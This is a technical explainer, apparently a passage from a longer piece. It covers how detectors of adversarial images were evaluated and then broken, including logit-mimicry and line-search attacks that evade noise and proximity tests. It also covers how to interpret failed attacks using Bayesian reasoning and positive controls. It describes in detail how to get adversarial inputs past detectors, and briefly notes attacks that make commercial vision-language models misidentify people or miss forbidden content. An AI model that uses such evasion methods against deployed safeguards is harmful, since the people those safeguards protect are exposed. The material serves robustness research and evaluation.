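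A smaller budget made the attacker's task harder. With ResNet-101, reducing the budget from 0.1 to 0.03 raised the worst detection rates to 57.1% and 41.8%. Many adversarial images still passed, with changes much harder to see than those allowed by the larger budget.

The detector was much more effective against gray-box attackers. At a 5% false positive rate and a budget of 0.03, it caught 97.6% of PGD images and 98.1% of CW images. Raising the budget to 0.1 lowered these rates to 89.6% and 57.0%, so even without knowing about the detector, an attacker could get 43% of CW images past it.

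For comparison, Yu and colleagues wrote similar adaptive attacks against two older detectors. Feature Squeezing compares the classifier's predictions before and after simple image transformations such as smoothing. On ImageNet, it caught at most 0.3% of the adversarial images, even with a 20% false positive rate. Artifacts, which looks for unusual internal features and uncertain predictions, caught as little as 1.8% on CIFAR-10. A worst case of 49% was a large improvement, at least against the attacks in the study.

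On CIFAR-10, where the attacker also had an L∞ budget of 0.1, the new detector's lowest detection rates were 37.4% at 20% false positives and 18.7% at 10%. At 20% false positives, it caught 99.8% of images from the cross-entropy attack with the lowest learning rate, but only 37.4% from the margin attack with the same learning rate. Testing only the first attack would have made the detector look almost perfect.

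Yu and colleagues say that CIFAR-10 violates both of their assumptions about natural images, and they recommend the detector only where both hold. They also acknowledge that it has a high false positive rate and is slow. It takes about 5 seconds to check a natural ImageNet image, including less than 0.1 seconds for the noise test and 4.5 seconds for the untargeted proximity test.

That slow test caught at most 15.4% of images in the main ImageNet experiment, at a false positive rate of 20%. Yu and colleagues keep it because they consider it crucial against attackers who accept any wrong label. In their separate experiment with such attackers, the full detector's worst detection rate was 34.2%, at a false positive rate of 10%.

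### Why the number of steps is not a distance

A step count measures distance only if every step covers about the same distance. Standard L∞ PGD comes close to this because it takes the sign of the gradient, which moves almost every pixel value by the same amount. Tramèr and colleagues inspected the detector's code and found that its PGD neither takes the sign nor normalises the gradient, so steps are short where the gradient is small and long where it is large. Yu and colleagues told them that leaving out the sign was intentional.

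Tramèr and colleagues report that the length of the cross-entropy gradient is often $10^{-5}$ or less when the classifier is confident, but can be as large as 1 when the top two classes are nearly tied. An image with a very confident prediction can thus need many attack steps even if the boundary is close. The gradient of the margin loss usually varies by no more than a factor of ten.

A simple example with two classes and a flat boundary shows how large the effect can be. Let $g$ be the gap between the two logits and $s$ the rate at which it changes per unit of L2 distance, so that the boundary is at distance $g/s$. The untargeted attack raises the loss on the predicted class, and each step reduces the gap by about $\alpha s^2/(1+e^g)$, which is tiny when $g$ is large. The targeted attack lowers the loss on the other class, and each step reduces the gap by about $\alpha s^2/(1+e^{-g})$,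 which hardly depends on confidence. Adding up the steps until the gap reaches zero gives approximately

$$K_u \approx \frac{e^g + g - 1}{\alpha s^2}, \qquad K_t \approx \frac{g + 1 - e^{-g}}{\alpha s^2}$$

The next table applies this to two images that are both 0.3 from the boundary, using the detector's ImageNet step sizes.

| Change in logit gap per unit of distance | Predicted probability | Untargeted steps | Targeted steps |
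|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.3% | about 1 | about 8 |
| 30 | 99.99% | about 45 | about 2 |

If two images are the same distance from the boundary, the more confident one looks far from it in the untargeted test and close to it in the targeted one. Tiny gradients therefore mainly distort the untargeted count. The targeted count depends on how steeply the logits change, so an attacker could reduce it by finding a point where they change more steeply, without moving closer to the boundary.

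Yu and colleagues' own measurements show a similar conflict between the two tests. On ImageNet, the targeted test took an average of 0.4 seconds for natural images and 1.1 seconds for PGD images, so the adversarial images seem farther from the boundary. The untargeted test took 4.5 seconds for natural images and 0.14 seconds for PGD images, which suggests the opposite. Both tests examine the same points and classifier, so at least one must be a poor guide to the distance to the nearest boundary.

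They knew part of the problem was that classifiers are often almost certain about natural images, so they gave the untargeted test a larger step size and a higher limit. On CIFAR-10, this certainty made the untargeted test take so many steps on natural images that it caught no adversarial images.

Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD, but they leave open whether it would have been more robust. Taking the sign of the gradient would also require a smaller step size. On a 224-by-224 colour image, changing every pixel value by 0.005 moves the image by an L2 distance of about 1.9, six times the average change Carlini and Wagner needed on ImageNet. Many natural images would therefore cross the boundary in one step, and the number of steps would carry little information.

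A detector can also estimate the distance to the boundary directly. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) runs a second CW attack on the input and measures how far the image has to move. Like the detector of Zhao and colleagues, it treats a short distance as suspicious. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) instead uses an iterative attack to estimate how close to linear the classifier is around the input.

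### How unnormalised gradients weaken an attack

Small gradients can also make an attack fail. The PGD attack succeeded only 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy loss but more than 32% of the time with margin loss. These figures match the gray-box results at a budget of 0.1 and 10% false positives. Success rates with the two losses usually differ by a few percentage points at most, so the large gap made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious, and they traced it to the missing normalisation.

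That explanation may not account for all the results. Yu and colleagues report using Adam for every attack, and Adam's rescaling should make the overall size of the gradient less important. But Adam doesn't balance the four loss terms against one another, so a term with a small gradient can still have little influence. The order of the losses is also reversed in the white-box results, where cross-entropy gets more images past the detector than the margin loss does.

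Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), tested the effect of normalisation more directly by attacking a CIFAR-10 network protected by one of the detector's tests. They first repeated the original style of evaluation on 100 images, with 50 unnormalised PGD steps and an L∞ budget of 0.031. The defence withstood this attack on 77% of the images. When they normalised the gradients and used 100 steps, this fell to 1%.

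Pintor and colleagues changed two things at once, so normalisation may not explain the whole drop. But the original attack also failed on eight of ten images when they removed the limit on distance, even though a solution certainly exists in that case, since a natural image from another class would do. They included only one of the detector's two tests, so their result doesn't establish that images can pass both, but it does show that a weak attack can make a defence look strong.

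### The reviewers' questions and the added attacks

A NeurIPS reviewer of Yu and colleagues' paper asked whether closeness to the boundary is universal, or "valid for any kind of classifier", and wanted the paper to discuss this limitation. The published version cites theorems by Fawzi and colleagues and by Shafahi and colleagues, but these don't guarantee that real photographs lie usefully close to a boundary. Its experiments cover three ordinary networks. The detector would need at least new thresholds for an adversarially trained network, whose boundaries tend to lie farther from natural images.

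The same reviewer asked what would stop an attacker from generating adversarial images until one passes the detector. Nothing would if the attacker can run the detector. The 49% worst case is the detection rate for the single attack that best evades the detector, but an attacker can try all six attacks on each image and keep any version that passes. If the six outcomes were independent, the detector would catch all six versions of only about 6% of images. The outcomes are probably correlated, so the figure could be much higher, but it can't exceed 49%.

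Another reviewer wanted to see more attacks, and pointed out that $L_3$ and $L_4$ are differentiable, so Yu and colleagues hadn't needed BPDA to approximate their gradients. A common form of BPDA treats the simulated step as a fixed shift, so it ignores how moving the image would change the step's direction and length. An exact calculation includes that change by differentiating the gradient itself, as second-order methods do.

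Yu and colleagues added this calculation with exact gradients to the supplement. The lowest detection rates were 53.6% at 20% false positives and 28.8% at 10%, slightly higher than with BPDA, and the attack took 31 seconds per image instead of 14. Exact gradients made the attack using the margin loss at the lowest learning rate considerably stronger, reducing detection at 10% false positives from 51.2% to 33.7%, but they didn't solve the problem of combining four terms.

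The reviewer also suggested the boundary attack, which uses only the system's decisions, not its gradients. It starts from an image that already fools the system and gradually moves it towards the original. Yu and colleagues ran it against the classifier and detector together, with a limit of 0.01 on the mean squared change in pixel values. The attack easily beat the noise test alone but had much more trouble once they added the proximity tests. They attribute the difficulty to the criteria being mutually exclusive.

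The boundary attack may also have failed because the noise test is random. The test draws fresh noise each time, so an image near the threshold may pass once and fail the next time, which can mislead an attack that relies on individual decisions. In their analysis of a different defence, Tramèr and colleagues note that the boundary attack performs poorly against randomised defences, so its failure here is weak evidence that no adversarial image can evade the detector.

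In reply to a comparison with adversarial training, Yu and colleagues reported another CIFAR-10 experiment with a budget of 0.03. Their detector caught 84.0% of images from their strongest PGD attack, while an adversarially trained network labelled 45.8% of PGD images correctly. These results are hard to compare because rejecting an image is not the same as labelling it correctly, and the two defences were tested against different versions of PGD. The comparison also leaves out the margin loss, which had been more effective in several of their CIFAR-10 experiments.

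Yu and colleagues suggest in the supplement that the main adversary "could be the optimal first-order attack algorithm" (one that uses only gradients) against the detector. They base this on three variations that had higher worst-case detection rates: a smaller budget, an attack without $L_3$ and $L_4$, and an attack that accepts any wrong label. Doing better than these variations doesn't show that the main attack is optimal, and the smaller budget only restricts the same attack further.

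The results without $L_3$ and $L_4$ also give a reason to doubt the suggestion. With the margin loss and a learning rate of 0.1, the detector caught 60.1% of images from the full attack at a 10% false positive rate, but only 30.4% when the attacker left out both terms. The two terms were meant to get images past the proximity tests, but in this setting they made the attack easier to detect. A simpler first-order attack could therefore do better in some settings. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues got almost every image past the detector with a simpler first-order attack that didn't combine these terms.

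## The attacks that found noise-robust adversarial images near the boundary

Tramèr and colleagues broke two detectors that use random noise, one by Roth and colleagues and the other by Yu and colleagues. Roth and colleagues' detector has no proximity test, but it tends to reject overconfident images as well as fragile ones. Both attacks were simpler than the ones the detectors' designers had tried, and both worked on nearly every image.

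### The "odds are odd" test

Roth and colleagues measure how noise changes the gap between two logits. If $y$ is the label that the classifier predicts for an image $x$, and $z$ is any other class, their statistic is

$$g_{y,z}(x) = \mathbb{E}_v\big[Z(x+v)_z - Z(x+v)_y\big] - \big[Z(x)_z - Z(x)_y\big]$$

where $v$ is random noise. A positive value means that noise favours $z$. Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so they standardise the statistic for each pair, using its mean and standard deviation on natural images. Each pair also has its own threshold. The test rejects an image if any class $z$ exceeds its threshold, and the class that exceeds it by most is the detector's guess at the correct label.

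When attackers ignored the test, it detected 99.1% of PGD images on a CIFAR-10 network and wrongly rejected 0.2% of natural ones. On five ImageNet networks, it detected at least 99.6% and wrongly rejected less than 2% of natural images.

Roth and colleagues used DeepFool to estimate the average L2 distance to the nearest boundary on another CIFAR-10 network, and found that PGD images were farther away (0.37) than natural ones (0.27). Noise still moved the PGD images' logits towards the correct class. When they plotted the probability of that class around an adversarial image, it rose on both sides as they moved away in random directions. They call the region this leaves for the wrong class an "adversarial cone".

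But noise alone did not restore the correct label. In their plots of average probabilities, the correct class's probability rose relative to the others but never became the highest. A test that checked only for changed labels would probably have missed many of these images.

### Two ways to fail the test

The statistic is easier to attack once it is split into a noise term and a confidence term:

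$$g_{y,z}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_v\big[Z(x+v)_z - Z(x+v)_y\big]}_{\text{noise term}} + \underbrace{Z(x)_y - Z(x)_z}_{\text{confidence term}}$$

The noise term is $z$'s average lead over $y$ on noisy copies of the image, and is negative if $y$ stays ahead. The confidence term is $y$'s lead on the image itself. The invented numbers below show how either term can make an image fail.

| Image | Lead of predicted class | Average lead under noise | Statistic |
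|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Adversarial, minimal change | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 |
| Adversarial, high confidence | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The high-confidence image has the largest statistic because its confidence can fall the furthest, even though it is not at risk of losing its label. Tramèr and colleagues note that CW tends to find images that are less robust to noise than natural ones, while PGD tends to find more robust ones. A detector tuned to natural images can catch both kinds.

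Roth and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the defence and ran PGD on a loss averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image. The test still detected 71.4% of the resulting images at a false positive rate of 4.5%. On two smaller networks it detected 75.5% and 81.3%. They also tried an attack that followed gradients through the test itself, but it worked less well. Averaging over noise improves the noise term, but the usual loss still rewards confidence, so the confidence term can keep growing.

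Results in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) suggest that confidence mattered a great deal. The paper applied the test to another CIFAR-10 network at several noise levels, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 10, so after clipping, more than 90% of the values in a noisy copy are exactly −1 or 1, almost at random, and very little of the image survives. The noise term must then be nearly the same for every image with a given pair of classes, so the test measures little besides confidence. At a false positive rate of 5%, it still caught 98.6% of high-confidence CW images and 88.2% of those from a noise-averaged version of the attack.

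### Copying the scores of a natural image

To get both terms right, Tramèr and colleagues picked a natural image $x^*$ from another class and searched for an adversarial image with the same logits, by minimising

$$\|Z(x') - Z(x^*)\|_2^2$$

This loss gives the attacker nothing for extra confidence. Once the logits match, the confidence term is exactly that of a natural image.

On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, this reduced the defence's accuracy to 17%. The noise term was still uncontrolled, and when they also averaged over noise, accuracy fell to 0%. Roth and colleagues' own noise-averaging attack had left a detection rate of 71.4%, so the quantity being averaged made the difference.

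Hosseini and colleagues had already published a similar attack called logit mimicry. For each class, they computed the average logits of natural images and of noisy copies of those images. The attack pulls the adversarial image's logits towards the clean average and the logits of its noisy copies towards the noisy average, giving the noisy copies three times as much weight. They tested it against the original statistic and a small neural network they had trained to recognise adversarial images from the same clean and noisy logits. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 5%, for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

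| Detector | High-confidence CW | CW with noise averaging | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| Neural network | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% |

Both detectors rejected mimicry images less often than natural ones.

The mimicry images were also nearly as robust to noise as natural images. At some noise levels, the correct class became the most likely on average for CW images, but this never happened for mimicry images, and the same kind of plot showed no adversarial cone for them. This matters for the mirror-point argument because a boundary that curves around adversarial images could make mirror points fragile. On this network, an attacker could find adversarial images for which noise no longer favoured the correct class.

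After Hosseini and colleagues retrained their neural network detector on mimicry images, which copy averages, it detected 62.7% of them, perhaps because images aimed at the same class have nearly the same logits, while those of natural images vary. Copying an individual natural image should avoid this similarity, but Hosseini and colleagues instead added the detector's output to the attacker's loss, which reduced detection to 1.7%. After 25 rounds of retraining against new attacks, the detector caught 83.1% of ordinary mimicry images but only 2.9% of images made to beat its final version.

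They conclude that no detector can rely on logits. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it covered one kind of detector on one classifier, and failing to train a good detector doesn't prove that none exists.

The approach also works against other detectors. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) attacked one that examines activations inside the network. They made adversarial images whose features matched those of a natural image, which cut the defence's accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

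But matching logits does not guarantee that an image will pass Yu and colleagues' proximity test. The test counts the gradient steps needed to reach the decision boundary, and two images with identical logits can need very different numbers of steps if the logits change at different rates around them.

### Searching along a line

Against Yu and colleagues' detector, Tramèr and colleagues didn't try to satisfy both tests at once. They first made a high-confidence adversarial image $x'$, which is robust to noise but tends to lie too far from the boundary. They then looked for a better image on the straight line between $x'$ and the natural image $x$:

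$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

The interpolated image is the natural image at $\alpha = 0$ and the high-confidence adversarial image at $\alpha = 1$. Just past the boundary, the label is wrong, but random noise can easily change it. Much farther along, the label is stable under noise but takes too many steps to change, so the attacker wants a point in between.

Bisection finds one by testing the midpoint of an interval and keeping one half. The attacker needs a larger $\alpha$ if the midpoint fails the noise test or still has the correct label, and a smaller $\alpha$ if it fails the proximity test. The paper swaps these two updates, which would be right if $\alpha$ were the weight of the natural image. Every point on the line stays within the budget because its difference from the natural image is $\alpha$ times that of $x'$.

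Within the original budget, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and to below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images on either dataset. In Yu and colleagues' own attacks, the detection rate never fell below 18.7% on CIFAR-10 or 26.4% on ImageNet with ResNet-101, even at the looser thresholds.

To illustrate the search, suppose the boundary is flat, the natural image is 0.3 from it, and $x'$ is 5.7 beyond it. The point $x_\alpha$ is then $6\alpha - 0.3$ past the boundary, whatever angle the line makes with it, because only perpendicular movement changes the distance to the boundary. Suppose also that the noise test requires a depth of at least 0.233, which corresponds to a flip rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$, and that the proximity test allows a depth of at most 0.4.

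| α | Depth past the boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | Fails the proximity test |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | Fails the proximity test |
| 0.125 | 0.45 | Fails the proximity test |
| 0.0625 | 0.075 | Fails the noise test |
| 0.09375 | 0.2625 | Passes both |

Less than 3% of the line passes both tests, but bisection finds a point that does in five attempts. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the mirror point's depth of 0.3 is also in this range.

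Measurements by Roth and colleagues suggest that treating the boundary as flat is reasonable for at least one CIFAR-10 network. On the way from a natural image to its PGD version, the label changed after 43% of the distance on average. The natural images were 0.27 from the boundary on average, so if the boundary were flat, the PGD images would be about 0.36 from it. The measured average was 0.37. Individual images may differ a lot from these averages. Based on the averages, though, the point past the boundary that is as far from it as the natural image is about 86% of the way along the line, so an ordinary PGD image would only have to move back a little to reach that point.

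Bisection can succeed only if the noise test starts to pass before the proximity test starts to fail. If the two criteria were mutually exclusive for adversarial images, every such line would have a stretch where both tests fail, and the search would end there. The trade-off that Yu and colleagues observed is real, but it helps the attacker. Because moving deeper improves one measurement and worsens the other, the attacker can tell from each failure which way to move.

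The boundary attack, which Yu and colleagues did try, also relies only on the detector's decisions, but it has to search the whole image space, while the line search only has to find one number, $\alpha$. Ten halvings narrow the range for $\alpha$ to about a thousandth of the line, which takes less than a minute on ImageNet at roughly five seconds per check.

### Why the four-term loss did worse

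Yu and colleagues' attack had the same aim and, in principle, far more freedom, since it could search the entire budget instead of one line. Part of the problem was that $L_2$ rewards moving away from the boundary while $L_3$ rewards moving back. Yu and colleagues wrote that $L_3$ and $L_4$ are "in direct conflict" with $L_2$ and might hinder the optimisation. The point where two opposing terms balance depends on how steeply each one changes, so it need not meet the detector's thresholds.

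A perfect optimiser might therefore return the wrong image. Suppose an image passes the tests whenever $L_2$ is below 0.1 and $L_3$ is below 4. Image A, with values of 0.05 and 3, passes. Image B, with values of 0.5 and 1, fails the noise test. But an attack that minimises the sum will return B, because its total is 1.5 and A's is 3.05. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because a better value doesn't always mean a stronger attack.

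Weights could have reduced this problem, but Yu and colleagues weighted only $L_1$ and used one weight for each dataset. The right balance probably differs between images, depending on how far each is from the boundary and how quickly its logits change. The Carlini-Wagner attack handles a similar problem by searching for a separate constant $c$ for every image. In the line search, $\alpha$ plays much the same role, setting the balance between robustness and proximity for each image based on the detector's actual decisions.

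The gradients of $L_3$ and $L_4$ also gave poor search directions. Each term simulates a single step, while the detector may take hundreds. When the classifier is very confident, the step that $L_4$ simulates hardly moves the image.

Replacing BPDA with exact gradients may have helped so little because exact differentiation ignores jumps in the gradient. The logits of a network like ResNet-101 are piecewise linear, so their gradient is constant within small regions and jumps between them. Those jumps determine where later steps will lead.

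The line search uses gradients only to make a high-confidence adversarial image, which is routine on an ordinary network. After that it needs only the pass or fail results of the real tests, so the attacker never has to approximate a step count or put it on the same scale as a probability.

### Cases the attack leaves open

For these networks, thresholds and budgets, counterexamples exist for nearly every image tested. Yu and colleagues' own results already implied that some existed. Their weaker claim, that natural images' behaviour is difficult to imitate, is also undercut, because a routine attack followed by a line search is enough to imitate it.

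Against adversarially trained classifiers, the first stage may fail. Roth and colleagues report that PGD with a budget of 8/255 left one such CIFAR-10 network with 55.2% accuracy. For the images that the network still classified correctly, the attacker has no wrong label to start from. Where PGD succeeds, robustness to noise may require little extra distortion. At $\sigma = 0.1$, ten times the noise that Yu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a flip rate of 1% requires a depth of only 0.233 past a flat boundary, while the budget allows a total L2 change of up to 1.74. OptMargin's small extra distortion on an adversarially trained network is consistent with this. The proximity test would also need a looser threshold on such networks, so a detector of this kind might add little to adversarial training, but this is a prediction from geometry, not a measured result.

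Smaller budgets are less likely to make the detector effective on ordinary networks. Yu and colleagues found that reducing the budget to 0.03 raised their detection rates, but they measured this with the four-term loss. Roth and colleagues needed a budget of only 2/255, about a quarter as large, to reduce a ResNet-101's accuracy on ImageNet from 77.0% to 7.2%. The minimum-distance theorem for noise-robust images doesn't help the defender much either. For a flip rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$, it requires an L2 change of at least 0.465, which is less than a third of an 8-bit brightness step per pixel value when spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image. The theorem doesn't rule out attacks with budgets between that limit and those used in the experiments, though an attacker might still find the search harder.

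The proximity test could also be better. Tramèr and colleagues leave two variants as exercises for the reader, one that takes the sign of the gradient and one that measures the actual distance to the boundary. The line search could run unchanged against either, because it only needs to know whether an image passes. If the boundary is flat, the search should also succeed against the test of true distance, since the mirror point is exactly as far from the boundary as the natural image. If the boundary curves strongly or a third class is nearby, there may be no point on the line that passes both the noise test and the proximity test.

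True distance also matters for the geometric question, because the 0% detection rates come from a test that counts PGD steps instead of measuring distance. On ImageNet, an image can pass the proximity test only if changing each pixel value by at most 0.03, the limit of the test's PGD, can change its label. That limit allows an L2 distance of up to 11.6, dozens of times the 0.32 that Carlini and Wagner needed for natural images. The attack therefore refutes the claim that no adversarial image passes both tests, but a step count cannot establish the stricter claim that these images are as close to a boundary in L2 distance as natural images are.

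## What a failed search for counterexamples can show

The line search does not settle the question for some systems, including adversarially trained classifiers and detectors that measure the true distance to the boundary. If an attack on such a system finds no adversarial image that passes both tests, there may be no such image, or the attack may have missed it. The more likely the attack was to find an image if one existed, the stronger the evidence that none does.

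### What a success proves and a failure doesn't

One counterexample refutes the claim that none exists, and anyone can check it by running the classifier and the two tests on the image.

An attack's success rate is only a lower limit on what the best attacker could achieve. If an attack works on 51% of images, the best attacker can succeed on at least 51%. If it works on none, the lower limit is 0%, which was already known before the search. A failed search therefore proves nothing about untried attacks and can at most provide probabilistic evidence about them.

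Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, use this asymmetry deliberately. They attacked commercial models that answer questions about images, using only basic techniques known for over a decade. In hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify people or miss forbidden content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. Because these simple attacks work, a determined attacker can do at least as well, but if they had failed, a better attack might still have worked.

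Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that one counterexample refutes a guarantee covering every change within some distance, but not a measured accuracy under attack, which already allows for failures. Yu and colleagues made the second kind of claim when they reported that their detector caught 49% of images from a particular attack.

Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A mathematician can reject a proof because it has a gap, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, a critic who finds a flaw in an evaluation removes the reason to believe the defence is robust, even without breaking it. They argue that researchers should presume a defence is not robust until a sound evaluation shows that it is.

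### Why an attack can miss images that exist

The table lists common reasons for an attack to fail even though counterexamples exist, with a way to check for each.

| Possible reason | Check |
|---|---|
| Too few steps or poor settings | Add steps and tune the settings until the success rate stops rising |
| Masked gradients | Try an attack that doesn't use gradients, and see whether the original attack always succeeds without a distance limit |
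| A loss whose lowest value isn't a successful attack | See whether images with a lower loss pass the detector more often |
| A bug | Inspect the code and run the attack on a network that is certain to be vulnerable |
| Too few images | Attack more images, including those that seem easiest to fool |
| Only one family of networks | Repeat the attack on networks with other architectures and training methods |

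An attack's settings can matter as much as the choice of attack. *WMAttack* (2026) describes an automated search over attack types, step counts, restarts and other settings, tested on AI agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. On Atari games, the attacks it found reduced one agent's reward by 1.034 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.497 for the baseline attacks. The search could also vary the size of the changes each attack made, so better optimisation may not explain the whole gain.

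A classifier masks its gradients if they are zero, tiny or misleading even though adversarial images lie nearby. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a paper on automated attacks, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) call masked and obfuscated gradients the most common reasons for incorrect robustness claims. If an attack that doesn't use gradients succeeds where PGD fails, PGD failed because of the gradients. If both fail, that is only weak evidence that no adversarial images lie nearby, since attacks that don't use gradients are often weaker. For example, the boundary attack has trouble with Yu and colleagues' randomised noise test.

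An image that minimizes a loss like Yu and colleagues' four-term one may still fail as an attack. A partial remedy is to run the real detector on every image the attack produces along the way and keep any that passes. This takes more computation, but an earlier image is often better than the final one.

Even if the attack has no flaw, the number of images limits what a failed search can show. Suppose a share $q$ of natural images have a counterexample within the budget, and the attack finds an existing one with probability $s$. By the same rule as for noisy copies that never change their label, a tester who sees the attack fail on $N$ random images can be 95% confident that $qs$ is below about $3/N$. With 100 images, this bound puts $q$ below about 3.3% if $s = 0.9$, but only below about 10% if $s = 0.3$. If masked gradients or a bug make $s$ zero, the failures put no limit on $q$, however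 many images the tester uses.

An average over ordinary images can also hide the weakest ones, so Jung and Szyller use "canaries", training images with deliberately wrong labels. They pick images that seem to lie close to a boundary, give each its most likely wrong label and train the network. If the network learns the wrong label, they look for a small change to the image that brings back the original one.

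For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network whose training images were 1% canaries, this worked on 91.10% of the canaries that the network had learned. An ordinary attack with the same L∞ budget of 8/255 succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images. Some of this gap is expected, because a canary's wrong label conflicts with the labels of similar images, which should make it easier to push the network back to the original label than away from a correct one. The gap shows that a network with unremarkable average robustness can still have much weaker points, but not how many natural images are that weak.

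### A worked example

Let $p$ be the probability, before the attack, that a particular natural image has a counterexample within the budget. If there is one, the attack finds it with probability $s$. If there is none, the attack is certain to fail. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a counterexample exists after a failure is

$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

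A failed search multiplies the odds that a counterexample exists by $1-s$, which is 0.1 for an attack with $s = 0.9$ and 0.7 for one with $s = 0.3$.

| Probability before the attack | After a failure, $s = 0.9$ | After a failure, $s = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 41% |
| 90% | 47% | 86% |
| 99% | 91% | 99% |

If the strong attack fails, someone who thought a counterexample was 50% likely to exist has good reason to doubt that it does, but someone who started at 90% should now be close to undecided. The weak attack's failure should hardly change anyone's estimate.

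The later line search gives a rough estimate of the power of Yu and colleagues' adaptive attack. It found counterexamples for nearly every ImageNet image tested, so almost every failure of the earlier attack was a miss. At the stricter thresholds, between 19% and 51% of the earlier attack's images passed every test, depending on the loss and learning rate. In most of the six settings, its power was closer to that of the weak attack in the table than to that of the strong one.

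The starting probability also needs justification. In 2017, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* examined ten detectors and concluded that properties people had believed intrinsic to adversarial images were not intrinsic. According to *AutoAdvExBench*, later work had shown by 2025 that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences were ineffective. This record favours a high starting probability, but critics tend to choose defences they expect to break, and failed attacks are seldom published. The mirror-point argument is a more specific reason to expect counterexamples when the boundary is nearly flat.

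Repeated failures each lower the odds that a counterexample exists by the same factor only if they are independent. With $s = 0.3$, seven independent failures lower the odds about as much as one failure with $s = 0.9$, because $0.7^7$ is about 0.08. But suppose the attack has a 30% chance of success only because there is a 70% chance that the defence masks its gradients, in which case every gradient attack fails. The first failure then lowers a probability of 50% to 41%, and the next six change nothing. Running PGD six more times with different random seeds is closer to this case than to running six independent tests.

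In practice nobody knows $s$. A tester who considers the strong and the weak attack equally likely should use the average, 0.6, so a failure lowers the probability of a counterexample from 50% to 29%. If a counterexample exists, the failure also raises the probability that the attack was the weak kind from 50% to 87.5%. To learn more from the failure, the tester has to measure the attack's strength separately.

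### A positive control

In a laboratory, a positive control is a sample that certainly contains what the test is meant to detect. If the test comes back negative, something is wrong with the test. Zimmermann and colleagues built the equivalent for attacks by altering a network so that every image has an adversarial example within the budget $\epsilon$. For each test image, they proceed as follows:

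1. Draw random "inner" points well within distance $\epsilon$ of the image, and one or more "edge" points at a distance of exactly $\epsilon$. The image itself counts as an inner point.
2. Run all the points through the original network up to its last layer and record the activations.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for inner points and one for edge points. If it can't separate the two groups perfectly, skip the image.
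4. Run the original attack on the altered network, starting from the image.

The edge points are within the budget and have a different label from the image, so each one is an adversarial example for the altered network. Everything before the last layer stays the same, including any feature that might have spoiled the original attack's gradients. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so its logits cover the same range as the original layer's, because very large or very small logits can make a weak attack fail.

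The attack's score is the share of images for which it finds an adversarial example, and the pass mark is 0.95. If random guessing with about as many tries does almost as well as the attack, the control is too easy. The control can be made harder by adding inner points or easier by adding edge points.

When a defense includes a detector, an adequate attack has to pass two versions of the control. In the regular version, the tester redraws the edge points until the detector accepts them. But the detector might reject almost nothing in this artificial problem, and then an attack that ignores it could still pass. The inverted version therefore uses edge points that the detector rejects and swaps the detector's accept and reject outputs, so the attack has to look for images that the detector would normally reject.

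Zimmermann and colleagues applied the control to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, three of which were detectors. Eleven of the evaluations failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of the corresponding defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

One of the two was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues. The original attack found the planted adversarial examples for only 4% of images. The code had left the network's batch normalisation layers unfrozen, so the network's behaviour changed during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze those layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted examples for every image. The corrected attack also reduced the defence's accuracy from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

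The other was the detector that they later broke by matching the features of a natural image. Its original evaluation scored 0.26 on the regular control and 0.63 on the inverted one because the attack had ignored the detector. Their attack scored 0.99. Roth and colleagues' detector was also among the thirteen. Its original evaluation failed the control, but the later attack that broke it passed.

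Passing the control is necessary for a trustworthy evaluation but not sufficient, since two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the attack moved images away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The control can't reveal this flaw because the altered network labels every starting image correctly. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so passing was weak evidence that the evaluation was sound.

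An attack can also fail the control and still break a defence, as four of the later attacks did. A low score on the control is therefore a reason to doubt an attack's failure to find counterexamples, but not the counterexamples it does find.

The planted examples may also be easier to find than real ones. An attack can be good at reaching the edge of the budget but poor at passing two tests when passing one makes the other harder. A control for the disputed case should use images known to pass both the noise test and the proximity test. The line search has produced many such images on ordinary networks, so anyone with a new attack can first check how often it finds a counterexample for the same natural images. Success there would not guarantee success on an adversarially trained network, where causing any misclassification can be hard.

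Suppose that a strong attack ($s = 0.9$) passes the control 95% of the time and a weak one ($s = 0.3$) passes 10% of the time. When the tester couldn't tell which kind of attack it was, a failed search lowered the probability of a counterexample from 50% to 29%. The same failure lowers it from 50% to 14% if the attack has passed the control, but only to 40% if the attack has failed the control. These pass rates are invented, but they show why a control is often more useful than another run of the same attack.

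### What a detection claim implies about classification

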